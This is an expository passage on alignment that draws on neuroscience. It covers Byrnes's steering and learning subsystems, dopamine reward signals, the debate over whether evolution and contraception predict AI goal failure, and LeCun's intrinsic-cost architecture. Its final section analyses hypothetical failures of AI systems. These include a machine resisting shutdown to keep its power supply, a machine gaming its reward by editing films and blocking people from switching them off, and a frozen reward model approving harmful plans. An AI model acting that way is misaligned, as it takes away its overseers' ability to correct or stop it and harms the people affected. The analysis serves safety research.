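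Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. It produces nothing useful at first and builds a world model from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies reflexes, drives and rewards, and genes fix most of it. In this account, squirrels and people have similar learning machinery, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social skills because their steering subsystems reward different things.

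Each subsystem processes vision separately. For example, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem detects expanding dark shapes overhead, which are often birds, and makes the mouse run. Byrnes argues that genes couldn't have connected this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own features and the genome couldn't specify in advance which neurons would represent birds.

Social motives make the problem harder. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of an admired scientist and feels ashamed. The steering subsystem helps produce the bad feeling, but it has no representation of "scientist" or "admiration". Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors. Laughter shows how one might work:

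1. A built-in circuit detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling, and makes a baby laugh.
2. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict when the laughter will come.
3. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections, and the others weaken.
4. As the child learns more abstract concepts, such as teasing, these become useful inputs as well. The assessor's prediction then allows the steering subsystem to respond to them.

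According to Asterisk, researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats, but Thought Assessors are still a hypothesis. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of them. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, like a value function, and others would predict reactions such as crying, goosebumps or running away.

If Byrnes is right, a goal can be a short pointer even though the genome doesn't contain it. Experience supplies the missing bits, because the assessor attaches to whatever concept helps predict the built-in reaction. But as in CoinRun, experience can leave the goal ambiguous. If the same person always feeds an infant in the same chair, the infant's reaction to food doesn't determine whether the assessor should attach to the person or the chair.

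Simple signals can also build on one another. Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The cause of the motion is often a hand, so the detector provides labels for learning to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can use hands and a built-in face detector to learn where someone is looking. Following another person's gaze then helps a child learn by imitation.

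Byrnes also argues that a capable learning subsystem doesn't produce moral motives by itself. He says high-functioning sociopaths can make elaborate plans and correctly explain what justice requires, but don't feel motivated by it. This fits the distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it. The evidence is limited, though, because Byrnes relies partly on a few people he has known.

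### One reward signal or several

Reinforcement learning normally uses a single number, and some dopamine neurons seem to signal one. Dopamine is a chemical that neurons use to communicate, and the responses of some neurons that release it closely match the reward prediction error:

δ = *r* + V(*s*′) − V(*s*).

Here *r* is the reward just received, V(*s*) is the estimated value of the previous situation and V(*s*′) is that of the new one. If an animal expects three drops of juice and gets five, with nothing more to come, δ is 2. If it gets the three it expected, δ is zero.

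Other evidence points to several signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note moves closer to or further from the song the bird memorised from its tutor when young. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain and on the social situation, making it far more complex than a fixed response to food.

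So dopamine isn't a single number broadcast to the whole brain, at least in flies. Byrnes assumes something similar for people, with a main reward signal for part of the learning subsystem and many specialised signals for the rest.

Even many signals together would carry far less information than the senses. A thousand signals, each carrying one bit per second, would supply 1% of Hinton's 100,000. But they could be much more useful than the same number of bits from a single reward, because separate signals for pain, nausea and loneliness indicate what went wrong.

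Chen and Macosko see further support in recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types according to the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types. Chen and Macosko interpret the deep structures as a reward function with many dimensions. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in these structures can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation.

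However, the number of cell types is a poor guide to the number of rewards, because many of these cells run reflexes. Swallowing alone requires circuits that coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. Chen and Macosko's cell counts are independent support for Byrnes's theory, but their interpretation isn't, because they credit him with inspiring the idea of two subsystems.

### Why people use contraception

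A built-in drive can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Chen and Macosko note that climate change has created a mismatch between the two, but caribou still migrate according to day length.

AI safety researchers more often discuss the human case. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. In *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI, Yudkowsky describes this as a very exact and very simple loss function that still produced people who don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness. He adds that contraception arrived very late in the history of human intelligence, during a burst of new technology, and that many of the conditions that had kept behaviour in line with fitness broke down at the same time. He expects a sharp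 gain in AI ability to have a similar effect.

Soares emphasises that understanding genetic fitness didn't make people pursue it. Their ancestors couldn't have reasoned about genes, and ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. People now can reason about genes, but they still don't eat for the sake of them. They invent condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their pleasures with calculations of fitness.

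The alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that this comparison confuses two situations. The CoinRun researchers tested the same agent they had trained, but nobody trained a person in the Stone Age and then moved that person to a modern city. Each brain learns from the beginning in its owner's environment, so Pope treats ancestral and modern people as separate training runs. Evolution shaped the learning process and the built-in rewards, but it couldn't directly adjust what anyone learned to value.

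Pope also argues that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have selected rewards that made people value it. A language model, by contrast, learns about human values from its training text.

Pope finds a taste for ice cream easy to explain. Evolution built circuits that reward sugar and fat. Eating ice cream activates these circuits, so the person wants more. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, but accepts that this is difficult, especially when the reward comes from a learned model whose exact behaviour its creators don't know.

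Pope's reply works well against using the example to show a learned goal failing to carry over to a new environment, because people who use contraception never had fitness as a goal. But it doesn't solve another problem. The built-in rewards were a proxy for fitness, and modern people can obtain them without having children. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models failed in a similar way when policies optimised against them. Developers, though, can correct a reward during training, whereas evolution can't correct one during a person's lifetime.

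Pope separately attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If people pass on even a ten-thousandth of their learning through culture, knowledge advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers already put most of their computation into training one large model, so Pope sees no comparable source of unused learning that an AI system could start to draw on. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI systems help to improve AI.

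Critics point out that other animals also pass on information, by teaching their young or by changing their surroundings, as beavers do with dams, so culture may not have removed the bottleneck so suddenly. Pope also says that once people understand why something happened in evolution, and see that the cause is absent from AI development, they should stop citing evolution at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would exclude most arguments from historical cases.

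The bandwidth argument is another reason to doubt the analogy. Natural selection works from roughly one result per lifetime, the number of descendants someone leaves, and can shape behaviour only through the genome. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, thousands or millions of times. Developers should therefore be able to specify a network's goals much more precisely than evolution could specify ours.

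Yudkowsky answered this objection in advance. In his view, people who say that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck give great weight to cases that produced no general intelligence, and little to the one case in which an outer optimisation process did produce one and the alignment broke. In a later interview, he agreed that natural selection has a much narrower bottleneck but suggested that this was in one sense an advantage, because it leads to simpler solutions. Pope sees no particular reason why either process should favour simplicity more than the other.

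Yudkowsky's answer addresses how much weight to give the evidence, but doesn't explain why a wider channel wouldn't help. We also can't tell from a single case which of its many features caused the outcome. However, his argument that reality corrects beliefs and not goals doesn't depend on evolution, so it could be right even if the analogy is flawed.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes sets out the argument from evolution but concludes that evolution isn't a great analogy for advanced AI. He prefers to compare AI training with what a brain learns in one lifetime. In that comparison, the training run corresponds to a life, and developers take the place of evolution by writing the reward function.

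### LeCun's fixed cost

The machine that LeCun proposed in 2022, with its world model, hard-wired drives and critic, resembles Byrnes's picture of the brain. The drives produce what LeCun calls an intrinsic cost, which works like pain or hunger. For a predicted state *s*, the total cost is

C(*s*) = IC(*s*) + TC(*s*),

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate of the intrinsic cost still to come. The machine considers various series of actions, adds up the cost of the states that each would lead to, and looks for the series with the lowest total.

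The critic learns from the intrinsic cost, so the machine's motives depend on what developers put into that fixed part. LeCun suggests terms for hunger, pain and curiosity, and terms that favour good outcomes for people, such as joy in nearby humans. Byrnes has criticised both kinds of term.

A machine that avoids hunger and pain has a reason to protect its power supply and resist shutdown, whatever its owner wants. Byrnes doesn't think developers could solve this by leaving such drives out. Curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all, and even a useful aim, such as designing a better solar cell, gives it a reason to stay switched on.

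LeCun describes the terms about people in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his reconstruction, people label frames of video for signs such as joy, and developers train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes identifies two ways for this to go wrong:

- The frozen network may approve of unfamiliar situations that its labellers would have hated. If the machine strapped people to beds and gave them heroin, they might keep thanking it.
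- The critic may wrongly predict a low cost for an unfamiliar plan, so the machine carries out something that even the frozen network would have scored badly.

Both errors are more likely to matter because the machine plans by searching for whatever scores best. Byrnes imagines a machine that enjoys films of happy people and starts editing its own films. It finds that certain strange textures produce extremely high scores, which gives it a reason to stop anyone from turning the film off.

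One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design receives the world model's learned features, not raw video. Byrnes answered that this creates new problems, because the features change as the world model learns while the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed, and people would have to label features they may not be able to interpret. Another commenter suggested making the world model change slowly enough for people to keep checking it. Thought Assessors would adapt to changing features by continuing to learn, but the signals they learn to predict would still come from fixed circuits, which somebody has to design in a machine.

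The design might be short. Byrnes guesses that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). A thousand lines of 50 characters, at 8 bits per character, come to 400,000 bits, which would fit into the genome thousands of times over. But nobody knows what those lines are, and Byrnes knows of no method for recovering them by training a system on films of people or human writing.
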